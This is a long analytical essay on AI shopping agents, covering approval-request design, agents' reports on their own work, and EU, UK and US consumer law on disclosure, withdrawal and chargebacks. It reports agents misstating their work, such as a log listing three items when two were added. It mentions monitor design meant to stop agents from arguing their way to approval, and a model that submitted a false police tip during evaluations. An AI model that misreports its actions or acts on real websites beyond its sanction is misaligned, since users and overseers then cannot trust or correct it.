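| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The estimated difference was 7.9 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half of the requests they saw were harmful, far more than a shopper would see, which probably kept them alert. With the plain description, they refused 45% of the harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many safe ones, refused 13.6%.

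But people took about twice as long with the two most detailed versions as with the short description, found them more demanding, and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. Spending 33 seconds on a $1,200 laptop is reasonable, but few people would spend that long on every small purchase.

Based on these results, an approval request for the coffee order could quote the buyer's words, "Buy me a bag of coffee", and state the consequence underneath, such as "This order sends you a bag every month. From next month, each one costs $42.95." The consequence statement in the experiment did not say whether the action broke the user's instructions, so people still had to compare the two. A shopping app could also point out the conflict, which might help busy buyers but would make them depend on the app to find it.

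### The agent's summary or the seller's data

An agent's account of its own work can be wrong, and people may believe it even when better evidence is on the screen. In one task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to have an agent put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the restaurant's page, visible in the same window, showed only two.

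In another experiment, 12 people judged whether an agent's answers were right, using different summaries of its work. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. They did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, recognising only 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, though the tasks differed between the summaries.

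The researchers then built a more polished version of that list, with links to the evidence, and tested it against the agent's ordinary record on 12 other people. People found errors faster with the list, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence in it higher, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The list used the agent's own record, so it showed a green tick beside a requirement even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

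Anthropic made a similar choice for its automated check, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. The company left out the explanations so that an agent couldn't use them to win approval. The check performed worse when the company included the explanations and the results of the agent's commands. This result comes from a program, but a well-written justification can also persuade people.

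A request for approval should show the items, total and renewal price from the seller's reply next to the instructions from the user's original message. Ordinary software can do this. The agent's reasons can be available to anyone who wants them, but they shouldn't replace the facts.

The seller's data has gaps too, because a seller may leave out the renewal price and has no reason to mention a cheaper rival. The agent's own account is useful here if it includes what the agent did not do. Participants in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know which sources the agent had skipped and what it had failed to find. One person in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* wanted to see the top three choices before the agent picked one. For the coffee, the request could include the $28 bag with free shipping, so the buyer could compare the two before approving either.

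### When to slow people down

Designers can also add friction by making the buyer do more than press "Approve". Researchers have tried cognitive forcing functions, which make people think about a problem before or while they receive an AI's advice. For example, an app could require the buyer to choose between "one bag" and "a bag every month", with neither preselected. The software could then reject an order that didn't match the buyer's choice.

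A question like this fits the evidence better than a general warning to be careful. The people in the flight simulation knew the software was imperfect, and the programmers knew the checks were incomplete, but both groups still missed many mistakes. The question also draws the buyer's attention to the one fact that is easy to overlook, but no one seems to have tested such a question on purchases by agents.

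Asking the buyer to confirm an order is most useful when the order differs from what they asked for or usually buy, or when they can't easily undo it. If the agent asked about every soap refill, buyers would probably start approving out of habit. People heeded phone permission warnings for longer when the warnings' appearance changed, so a request to approve a new subscription should at least look different from a request to approve soap.

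## What consumer law requires a person to be shown before buying

Consumer law limits designers' freedom to decide what an approval request shows. In the EU, the UK and the US, sellers must tell buyers certain things before they pay, such as the full price or the terms of a renewal. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules assuming that the buyer would be reading a page. When an agent orders through a shop's tools, the shop may give the agent all the required information without the buyer seeing any of it.

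For each rule, it matters who must receive the information, whether giving it to the agent is enough, and whether the seller or the platform must provide it. Courts have answered some of these questions for websites, but hardly any for agents.

### What a shop must tell a buyer in the EU

The main EU law is the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, which every member state has written into national law. It applies to distance contracts, which a buyer and seller make without meeting. If the coffee shop sold to someone in the EU, this directive and two other directives would cover most of what the buyer could have noticed on the shop's pages.

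| What the buyer should know or decide | Rule | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The total price, including shipping | Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6 | The seller |
| That the order renews, what each period costs and how to end it | Consumer Rights Directive, Articles 6 and 8 | The seller |
| Whether to pay for the $4 extra | Consumer Rights Directive, Article 22 | The seller |
| That placing the order means having to pay | Consumer Rights Directive, Article 8 | The seller |
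| Whether the order contains a mistake | E-Commerce Directive, Article 11 | Whoever runs the online ordering service |
| How much the payment is and who receives it | Payment Services Directive and its technical standards | The buyer's bank or card issuer |

Under Article 8, the shop must make the consumer aware of the price and the length of the contract clearly and prominently, directly before the consumer places the order. It therefore can't disclose the renewal only in its linked terms.

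Breaking some of these rules costs the seller money. A buyer doesn't have to pay shipping or other additional charges that the seller failed to disclose. Under Article 22, the seller also needs the buyer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the seller relied on a pre-ticked box instead, the buyer can get that payment back.

A tool input that defaults to "true" has the same effect as a pre-ticked box, so Article 22 probably covers it too. The case is harder when an agent reads the schema and sends "true" itself, because the shop can argue that it received an express choice and the buyer can reply that nobody asked them.

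### The words on the button

Article 8 also requires the seller to make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If ordering involves "a button or a similar function", its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise the consumer isn't bound by the order.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this strictly in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A customer booked four double rooms at a German hotel through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "Buchung abschließen" ("complete booking"). The customer never arrived, and the hotel demanded €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, so the hotel couldn't rely on information elsewhere in the booking process. It left the German court to decide whether German speakers necessarily connect the word "Buchung" with having to pay.

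The hotel stood to lose the money because of a button on Booking.com's website. A shop that takes orders through a shopping agent's app likewise depends on another company's screen.

In *Conny* (2024), the court held that the rule applies even when the consumer might never have to pay, although the consumer may choose to keep the contract. Conny helps tenants in Germany recover excess rent and charges a fee only if it succeeds. A tenant had ordered the service with a button that didn't mention payment.

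*Conny* may matter for people who approve limits in advance. Someone who signs a mandate to spend up to $40 if the agent finds suitable coffee agrees, like the customer in *Conny*, to a payment that depends on a later event. By analogy, the screen where they sign should state plainly that they may have to pay. But that case involved an order with one known company, whereas a user might sign a mandate before the agent has chosen a shop.

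It is also unclear whether a tool counts as "a similar function". If it does, *Fuhrmann-2* suggests looking only at the tool's label, so "place_order" might fail where "place_order_with_obligation_to_pay" would pass. That would be odd, since the label must be easily legible but the buyer would never see it. If a tool doesn't count, the labelling rule doesn't apply, but the seller must still get the consumer's explicit acknowledgement. No court seems to have ruled on either reading. A cautious shop can avoid the problem by sending the buyer to its own checkout, as most of Shopify's partners do, where an ordinary button can show the required words.

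### Correcting mistakes and approving the payment

Article 11 of the E-Commerce Directive (2000) requires online sellers to give consumers effective and accessible technical means of finding and correcting input errors before they order. Shops usually do this with an order review page. A structured interface can meet the technical part of this requirement well, because the cart tool returns the cart's contents and the agent can replace them.

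An agent can only compare the order with its own understanding of the request. Suppose the buyer wanted decaf and the agent took the request to mean ordinary coffee. The agent's message and the shop's reply would agree, and only the buyer could spot the mistake. The shop can fairly say that it offered a means of correction and that the error happened before the agent contacted it. Arguably, the platform that took the buyer's instruction should offer its own review, but Article 11 doesn't clearly require this.

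The article has an exception for contracts made entirely by email or "equivalent individual communications". A seller might argue that messages between an agent and a server qualify. This argument looks weak, because the messages follow the same format for every customer and the directive's introduction warns service providers against using the exception to avoid the rules.

The payment rule is more clearly about a person. Under the second Payment Services Directive, banks must generally check an online payment with two independent factors, such as the customer's phone and fingerprint. The technical standards require the payer to be "made aware" of the amount and the recipient. This is the bank's request in the coffee example. The bank owes this duty to its own customer, so the shop can't satisfy it by sending data to an agent.

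The payment rule is hard to apply to approval in advance, because the customer must authenticate a specific amount and payee, and a $40 limit is not a specific amount. Card payments where the final sum is not yet known, such as hotel deposits, offer a partial precedent. The customer approves an exact amount for the bank to block, and the eventual charge can be lower. A bank could perhaps treat the $40 limit the same way if the customer had named the shop, but if the agent were free to choose the shop, the bank would have no payee to show.

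Banks can also skip the check for some payments, including many online payments of up to €30. A person or an agent could therefore buy a cheaper bag of coffee without a request from the bank.

### Whether telling the agent is enough

A seller can reasonably argue that giving the required information to the buyer's software agent is enough. Article 8 allows the seller to "make available" the information in a way that suits the means of communication, and structured data seems suitable when the buyer chose to shop through software. The seller also can't see the buyer's screen or control what the agent passes on.

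The opposing argument is that the directive protects the consumer, who is by definition a human. In *Content Services* (2012), the Court of Justice held under an earlier directive that a company hadn't "given" consumers information by emailing them a link to it, because they had to take a further step to read it. Putting the information in a message field that the buyer never sees seems even less likely to count. But that case concerned the confirmation a customer keeps rather than the notice before an order, and an agent, unlike a link, can read the page for the customer.

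The buyer's argument seems stronger for the price, the renewal and the obligation to pay, because the seller must make the consumer aware of these or get an acknowledgement, not just make the information available. Few people read the rest of Article 6's long list, such as how to complain, so the seller's argument is more convincing there.

It is also uncertain when a buyer who approved limits in advance "places the order". If they do so by signing the mandate, the seller can't show them the final price, because nobody knows it yet. If the order is placed when the agent buys the coffee on Wednesday, the buyer may not be there to see the price.

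The duty normally stays with the seller, but a platform can share it. In *Tiketa* (2022), about a Lithuanian company that sold tickets for an event organiser, the Court of Justice held that both the intermediary and the organiser can count as the trader. However, that intermediary was acting for the organiser, whereas a shopping agent is supposed to act for the buyer.

Even then, a platform may have duties of its own. Since 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required online marketplaces to explain the main factors behind their rankings and to state whether each seller is a business. The directive counts software that lets consumers make contracts with other traders as a marketplace. An agent's app that completes purchases seems to fit, though no court appears to have decided this. If it does fit, the platform would have to explain in general terms what could place the $24 bag above the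 $28 one.

### Subscriptions and fees in the United States

The US has no general list of required disclosures like the EU's. The main federal law on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which applies when a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must provide "text" that clearly and conspicuously discloses all material terms before it obtains the customer's billing information. It must also get the customer's express informed consent before charging them and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

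The duty falls on whoever charges the customer, here the shop. The shop's server does send the agent text, but it would be harder to call a renewal price conspicuous to the customer when it is two levels deep in a field called "next_price". The law also requires the consumer's consent, so a shop that hears only from an agent is taking a risk.

ROSCA requires sellers to disclose a subscription's terms before taking billing information, which is easy to do in a structured interface. The shop can send the renewal terms with its first price, long before the agent supplies a card or payment token. This order became an issue in the FTC's June 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, which alleged that the company had signed up millions of people for Prime subscriptions without their consent and made cancelling difficult. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers'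 billing information on its website before disclosing Prime's terms.

Amazon settled about a week later, shortly after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, for which about 35 million customers were potentially eligible. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and make cancelling easy. The FTC said Amazon could no longer use a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

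Most of those changes concern screens, so they would not help a customer whose agent signs up through a tool. The requirement of informed consent would still apply, but the FTC would need different evidence. In the Prime case, it could examine the pages Amazon showed to customers. In a case about agents, it would need both the seller's replies and a record of what the platform displayed, which would often belong to two different companies.

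In October 2024, the FTC issued more detailed subscription rules, known as the "click-to-cancel" rule. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives. The court didn't rule that the substance was wrong. The FTC has since started again by asking for public comments, but this kind of rulemaking is slow. Sellers still have to follow ROSCA, state laws, and the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

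Some of these rules depend closely on a screen. California's law, for example, requires a seller to present the renewal terms in "visual proximity" to the request for consent, or close to it in time if the offer is spoken. In a structured reply to a software agent, the "next_price" field can be right beside "price" without a person seeing either. The platform could show the $42.95 renewal price next to the button on its approval screen, but the law makes the seller responsible for presenting the terms this way.

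Unlike ROSCA, the federal rule on fees that StubHub allegedly broke covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, so it doesn't apply to the coffee's shipping charge. But it is wider than ROSCA in who must comply, since it applies to any business that offers, displays or advertises a price for these, and the FTC includes third-party platforms. An agent's app could therefore break the rule itself by showing a ticket price that leaves out a compulsory fee. In interactive media such as apps, the disclosure has to be "unavoidable", so a summary that may or may not mention the fee isn't enough. It is less certain whether a seller breaks the rule by sending an agent the price first and the fee in a later reply.

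If a shop tells a buyer's human assistant about a renewal, a long-standing rule in American courts generally treats the buyer as knowing about it too. The rule is harder to apply to software, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. On that view, telling a software agent about the renewal is more like putting a letter in the buyer's mailbox. Whether that is enough depends on the law in question, and ROSCA requires informed consent.

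In a recent case about Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, a court also treated the user as the one who acts. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems. But the case concerned a law against computer intrusion, so a court could agree that the buyer visited the shop through an agent and still find that the buyer never learned about the renewal.

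### The UK regulator's two papers

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance and a research paper on agents on March 9, 2026. The guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

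Most of the CMA's examples are agents that a business uses to deal with its customers, such as one that handles refunds. One is closer to a shopping agent. It asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deal. The CMA says the company offering this service should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A platform that recommends coffee would have good reason to do the same.

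The guidance doesn't address whether a shop that informs a customer's agent has informed the customer. The UK kept the EU's button rule in its own 2013 regulations, so British courts may face the same argument about tools. They may look at EU judgments but no longer have to follow new ones.

*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) discusses the risks to people who delegate. One is over-reliance, in which users may accept an agent's decisions too readily and, over time, become less able to examine them or step in. This fits the research on pilots and programmers, although the paper offers no new measurements. It recommends clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override the agent.

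For its example of an agent that manages shopping and household bills, the paper suggests safeguards that include compulsory confirmation for high-risk actions. It doesn't define "high-risk", and a simple price limit would again miss the coffee subscription. The paper also warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" if its provider earns more from some purchases than others. Confirmation helps less with that problem, because a buyer can confirm a poor choice without knowing a better one existed.

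The CMA doesn't want sweeping new rules for AI, which it thinks could hold back growth. In October it joined the UK's financial, privacy and communications regulators in a statement on personal agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from the regulators' joint forum, the DRCF, sets out how existing law applies to these agents and how the four regulators will work together.

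However, existing law may be hard to apply. Judges often decide whether a practice is unfair by asking how it would affect an average consumer's decisions. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, ask whether that test still makes sense when software makes the decisions. A plain list of products doesn't usually mislead a person, but its order can strongly sway an agent. A court could therefore reach different conclusions about the same shop depending on whether it considers an average person or an average agent.

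### Inform people, inform agents, or regulate agents

One response is to keep requiring that a person sees the important facts. This fits existing laws best, especially those that require consent, and it doesn't assume that the agent is competent or loyal. But people often don't read the disclosures the law requires. If every purchase came with Article 6's full list, buyers could easily miss the renewal price among details such as the shop's complaints procedure. Waiting for a person to read the facts would also remove much of the benefit of an agent that can buy tickets while its user sleeps. The case for this approach is strongest if it covers only a few facts, such as the total, any later charges and the seller's name.

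Another response is to redesign disclosure for agents. Behavioural researchers have argued for years that long lists overload people, but software can read a long list and pick out what matters to a particular buyer. The law could therefore require sellers to give agents more information than they must give people, in a standard format. The EU has begun to require this for some products. Its digital product passport, which it is introducing in stages up to 2030, will provide structured data on matters such as materials and repair.

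Lawmakers could instead conclude that sellers need to disclose less because agents can find information elsewhere. This would shift the risk to the buyer, who would depend on how well their agent searches. In the experiments described earlier, agents often stopped at the first page of results or accepted the first offer, so it's too early to rely on them to find what sellers don't disclose.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, has drafted model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. The rules would ban online interfaces that distort or impair an assistant's ability to do its job. This ban would cover a misleading tool description that no human reads, and nobody would have to show how an average person would have reacted to it. The rules would also generally stop shops from blocking assistants, which would help assistants compare prices.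 But a shop can have good reasons to block them, for example to stop bots from buying up concert tickets.

Sending agents more data would solve the problem when a website's reply leaves out the renewal price, but not in the coffee example, where the shop sent the price and the agent didn't mention it.

Regulating the agents themselves deals with that gap more directly. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review in July 2026, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher suggest a standard label, similar to the nutrition label on food, that shows which sources an agent consults, how it weighs its recommendations and whether it favours affiliated sellers. Independent auditors would check the labels. They would also let users move their preferences and purchase history to a competing agent, which would make it easier to leave one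 that served them badly.

Bartholomew and Becher's last measure for users is an "off button" for shopping decisions that people have personal or political reasons to make themselves, such as choosing a gift or joining a boycott. Besides objecting to bad deals, they argue that people form tastes and practise judgement by shopping, and that an agent trained on past purchases could keep someone's choices fixed. Because the technology changes quickly, they want any new law to expire unless legislators renew it.

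A user would learn more from these measures about the agent than about a particular order. A label could show that the agent earns commission from the coffee shop, but not that this bag renews at $42.95. An off button helps someone who already wants to take over, but the coffee buyer has no reason to press it. The approaches work better together, with the seller required to send the renewal price in a standard field and the platform required to show it. UCP's disclosure rule already resembles this, but the protocol is voluntary.

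### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon regulate shopping agents directly. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national implementing laws. The Consumer Rights Directive would remain, though the Commission has also proposed simplifying it.

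Article 26 of the proposal covers companies that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. According to Legal 500, this software can be a retailer's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. When people first use the agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set, or none. They could change this setting at any time. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the company would also have to send them a lasting record of their choice.

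If the user has chosen to confirm a purchase, the agent would have to show key information first, including the price and the seller's identity. The company behind the agent would then have its own duty to inform the person, which partly answers the question that current law leaves open. In the coffee example, someone who confirms every purchase would see the price, and should see the renewal if it counts as key information. Someone who confirms only purchases above $40 would see nothing, unless they had also set a criterion for recurring charges.

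A user who chose no confirmation would see nothing before the purchase either. The proposal's introductory text states that such users keep their consumer rights, so they could still use them afterwards. Article 27 would ease the information duties when both the buying and the selling are automated. That is sensible for details that only software would read, but it could also remove a reason for the seller to state the renewal price clearly.

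The strictest rule would apply when the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent would have to disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation, even if the user had turned confirmation off. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask for confirmation each time. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück whose work the Commission drew on, told the trade press that disclosure should keep agents from becoming "double agents".

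This rule would address a risk that a price limit doesn't. But if most agents earned commission, users would see the same notice with almost every order and might start approving orders out of habit. A platform could make that less likely by showing the best option that earns it no commission next to the one that does.

The proposal also has a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this ban would apply to every business with an online interface, whereas the EU's existing ban on manipulative design covers only online platforms. The proposed ban protects consumers but doesn't mention their agents. A regulator could argue that a misleading tool description distorts what the consumer buys, though the European Law Institute's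 wording would make that argument unnecessary.

Consumer groups broadly favour the proposal. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* welcomes clearer limits on what businesses can do. Industry groups had opposed new legislation before the proposal appeared. DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* pointed out that the Commission's own scrutiny board had found the evidence for the act not robust enough. That criticism concerned an earlier review of consumer law as a whole, not the rules on agents.

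Another objection is that the act places too much of the burden on users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares its off switches for addictive features with cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate. She leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis, but the comparison also fits Article 26. Most people will choose a confirmation setting when they install an agent, before they know what mistakes it makes, and many will probably pick whichever option lets them start soonest. The ban on manipulative interfaces should stop a platform from steering them towards turning confirmation off, but the proposal still leaves the decision to them.

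The proposal is not yet law. When it came out, neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position, and they can change any of it. The rules would apply only 12 months after the final act enters into force. EU laws of this size usually take more than a year to negotiate, so the agent rules are unlikely to apply before 2028. Until then, a shop in the EU that sends its renewal price only to an agent has to rely on an argument about the existing directive that no court has yet accepted.

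## Finding and undoing a bad purchase afterwards

The right coffee arrives three days after the agent ordered it, and the charge on the card matches the $34.95 the buyer approved. About a month later the card shows another charge, for $42.95, and the buyer learns about the subscription.

It would matter less that buyers hadn't seen the renewal price before paying if they could reliably spot the charge afterwards and get their money back. But that requires someone to notice the problem while a remedy is still available, and someone to have kept the evidence.

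### How long a mistake stays hidden

A buyer who opens a parcel and finds size 8 shoes instead of size 10 knows at once that something went wrong. The $4 extra is harder to spot because it is part of a total the buyer expected. The buyer can see the renewal only when the second payment goes out. A buyer may never find out that another roaster sold similar coffee for less, since the coffee is fine and they agreed to the price.

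Many people don't act on recurring charges even when every card statement lists them. When a bank replaces a customer's card, some subscriptions lapse unless the customer gives the seller the new details. In *Selling Subscriptions*, a 2023 study of ten popular services, the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used card replacements to test whether subscribers noticed their charges. Cancellations jumped in the months when subscribers got a new card, which suggests that many had been paying for something they no longer wanted. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

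Since 2020, Visa's rules have required sellers to warn customers at least seven days before a free or discounted introductory period ends, and to include a link for cancelling. The coffee buyer should therefore get an email reminder before the price rises to $32. But an agent that sorts the buyer's inbox might file the email away, and if an agent gave the shop its own address, the email might reach only the agent.

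A visible page doesn't ensure that anyone notices a mistake either. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website, which was made for people, without needing a special interface for agents. The tip was marked as spam, and detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article. Anthropic disclosed the incident that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

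Unlike a purchase, a false tip produces no parcel or bill that would expose it, and the same is true of many web actions. If an agent gives a shop the customer's age and pregnancy status, as in Huang's dress example, the customer gets no monthly statement listing what was shared. The customer can ask the shop to delete the data, and EU law often gives them a right to deletion, but they first have to know that the shop has it.

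### What each record shows

An agent usually leaves more evidence than a person who clicks through a shop and closes the tab. Different companies hold different parts of it:

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation | The shop and the buyer | The items, the total and often the renewal terms | What the buyer saw before the purchase |
| Card statement | The bank and the buyer | The seller, date and amount | The items |
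| Agent's activity log | The platform | The user's request, the agent's calls and the shop's replies | Offers the agent never requested |
| Shop's order record | The shop | The order and the terms the shop sent | What the user asked the agent to do |
| Mandates and signed receipts | The shop, payment companies and agent, in parts | The limits the user approved and the order that used them | The conversation before the user signed |

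To find out why the coffee order became a subscription, the buyer would have to combine several of these records. The shop's record shows that the shop sent the renewal price. The platform's log shows that the agent received it, and whether the agent passed it on. A buyer who has only the confirmation and the statement can prove that they paid for a subscription, but not who was at fault.

Signed records are harder to falsify than ordinary logs. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce* describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which links the customer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the outcome of the purchase in a record that nobody can alter afterwards. Mastercard promises "clear proof of authorisation, accountability and recourse". The signatures can prove that the user approved a $40 limit, but not that they understood it allowed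 a subscription, because that depends on what the agent told them and what the screen showed.

None of these records shows options the agent never found. If the agent searched one shop, its log lists that shop's results but not the $28 rival sold elsewhere. The buyer could search again a month later, but the rival's price may have changed by then. Running the same request through the agent again isn't a reliable test either, because it may choose a different coffee. Payment systems, by contrast, produce the same result from the same input, and Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), on a blog by Bank of England staff, explains that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on this predictability.

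A platform could fill part of this gap by saving the search results with each order, along with the time of the search and the options the agent rejected. The buyer could then see that the $28 bag was in the results and the agent rejected it. The log would still omit shops the agent never contacted, and it would contain a detailed shopping history that some buyers would not want the platform to keep.

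### Returning a purchase in the EU

A buyer in the EU often doesn't need any of this evidence. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, people can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether the buyer, the agent or the shop made the mistake. The seller must refund the price and standard delivery, though the buyer usually pays to send the goods back and may get a smaller refund if they used the goods more than necessary to check them.

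Since June 19, 2026, sellers that make contracts through an online interface must also provide a withdrawal function. It must be prominent, available throughout the withdrawal period and labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The buyer gives their name and identifies the order, then presses a second button to confirm. The seller must promptly send the buyer an acknowledgement with the date and time as proof.

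The withdrawal function is a checkpoint after the purchase, and lawmakers again designed it for a screen. EU law commonly defines an online interface as any software, so a shop that sells only through tools for agents would probably need a withdrawal function too. The rule doesn't require that an agent be able to call it. A shop could easily add a withdrawal tool alongside its ordering tool, and an agent could then cancel a wrong order as quickly as it had placed it.

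The 14-day withdrawal period is better suited to returning the wrong shoes than to cancelling a hidden renewal. When a seller delivers goods regularly, the period starts with the first delivery. The coffee arrived on day 3, so the buyer's right to withdraw ended on day 17, about two weeks before the first payment of $42.95.

The buyer might get more time in two ways. First, the withdrawal period is 12 months longer if the seller didn't inform the buyer of the right to withdraw. As with the price, it is unsettled whether a shop can inform a buyer by sending data to their agent. If it can't, a buyer whose agent alone received the notice could have the extra 12 months. The second way comes from *Sofatutor* (2023), about an online learning service with a free trial that turned into a paid subscription. The Court of Justice held that customers generally have only one right to withdraw, at the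 start, but get another when the paid period begins if the seller hadn't clearly told them what it would cost. Because the coffee is a product with a cheap first month rather than a service with a free one, the buyer would have to persuade a court to extend that reasoning.

Some purchases carry no right of withdrawal, including hotel rooms and concerts for a fixed date and goods made to order. The concert tickets that an agent bought while its user slept are one example. For these purchases, an approval request or a well-chosen limit beforehand protects the buyer better than anything they can do later.

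### Mistakes under American contract law

US buyers have no general right to return something bought online, so a buyer who missed the renewal depends on the shop's returns policy, consumer law or contract law. The main statute on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted in some form.

Under Section 14 of UETA, two parties' "electronic agents" can make a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent here is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, such as a shopping agent or a shop's server. The coffee buyer therefore can't escape the contract just because no human saw it. According to the act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from people's decision to program and use the machines.

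Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes. If the buyer types 11 bags of coffee instead of 1 on the shop's website, they can cancel the order if the shop's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the shop promptly, return the coffee as the shop reasonably asks, and not have benefited from it. The comments suggest that a seller can avoid such claims by having its system show the individual a confirmation screen with everything they entered.

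The law is much less clear if the buyer asks for one bag and their own agent orders 11. Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual" while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and the comments describe it as a rule about human error. On a plain reading, it doesn't apply here, because the buyer's own agent made the error, not the buyer.

The buyer could answer that the agent is only a tool, as American law usually treats software, so its mistake is the user's, just like a typing error. This argument is reasonable, but the shop has a good reply, because its cart tool returned "quantity: 11" before the order and would have accepted a correction. The buyer would then have to argue that a human being must get the chance to make the correction, and the example of a confirmation screen shown to the individual gives that argument some support. No court seems to have decided the point.

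Neither reading helps the buyer of the coffee subscription much. The agent ordered the plan the shop offered at the price it stated, and nobody sent a wrong number. The buyer has also benefited from the first bag by drinking the coffee.

Another part of Section 10 may be more useful for mandates. If two parties agree to a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A shop that agrees to check orders against a user's signed limits, then accepts an order for 11 bags when the limit is one, might fall under this rule. That would give sellers a reason to enforce the limits that AP2 leaves them to check. The rule wouldn't help a user who never set a limit on renewals.

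UETA leaves everything else to ordinary contract law, which lets people out of a contract over a one-sided mistake mainly when the other party had reason to know about it or when enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A roaster should be suspicious of an order for 1,000 bags to a flat, but could assume that an order for 11 came from an office. UETA's drafters wrote in their comments that programs might one day act autonomously and learn from experience, and they left it to judges to interpret the act accordingly.

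### When a payment counts as unauthorised

Most buyers with a problem will contact their bank before considering contract law. In a chargeback, the card issuer takes a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank, which usually takes it from the merchant. Card networks allow this for reasons such as fraud, goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, and charges made after a subscription was cancelled. The customer often has around 120 days, so a chargeback can still work long after the EU's 14-day withdrawal period ends.

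A purchase the customer never wanted may not count as unauthorised in law. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a debit card payment is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. In the official interpretation's example, a family member or co-worker spends more than the customer allowed, and the customer is liable for all of it.

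By that reasoning, a buyer who gave an agent a card number and told it to spend at most $40 would bear the loss if it spent $400. However, the act uses the word "person", and a program isn't one, so a bank might have to treat the company running the agent as the person with the card. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, warns that payments by agents may create new gaps in the act. The rule for credit cards has a similar result, because a payment isn't unauthorised if whoever made it had real or apparent authority.

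Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* also warns that banks treat an agent's wrong purchase as one the customer authorised. The article relies largely on the chief executive of Nametag, which sells identity checks, so his emphasis on verifying users again is unsurprising. His advice to give the agent a separate account with a small balance is still sound, since it works like the prepaid card that would have stopped the coffee renewal.

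In American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, an American Express executive named Gebb promised that the company would cover errors involving the agent. Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that no other card provider offered this. Such a promise could make up for some of the checking that buyers don't do, because it would give the card company its own reason to keep bad agents off its network. Its value depends largely on what American Express accepts as an error. An agent that buys size 8 instead of size 10 has clearly made one, but an agent that buys a $24 bag with automatic renewal, when the user asked for "a bag of coffee", may not have.

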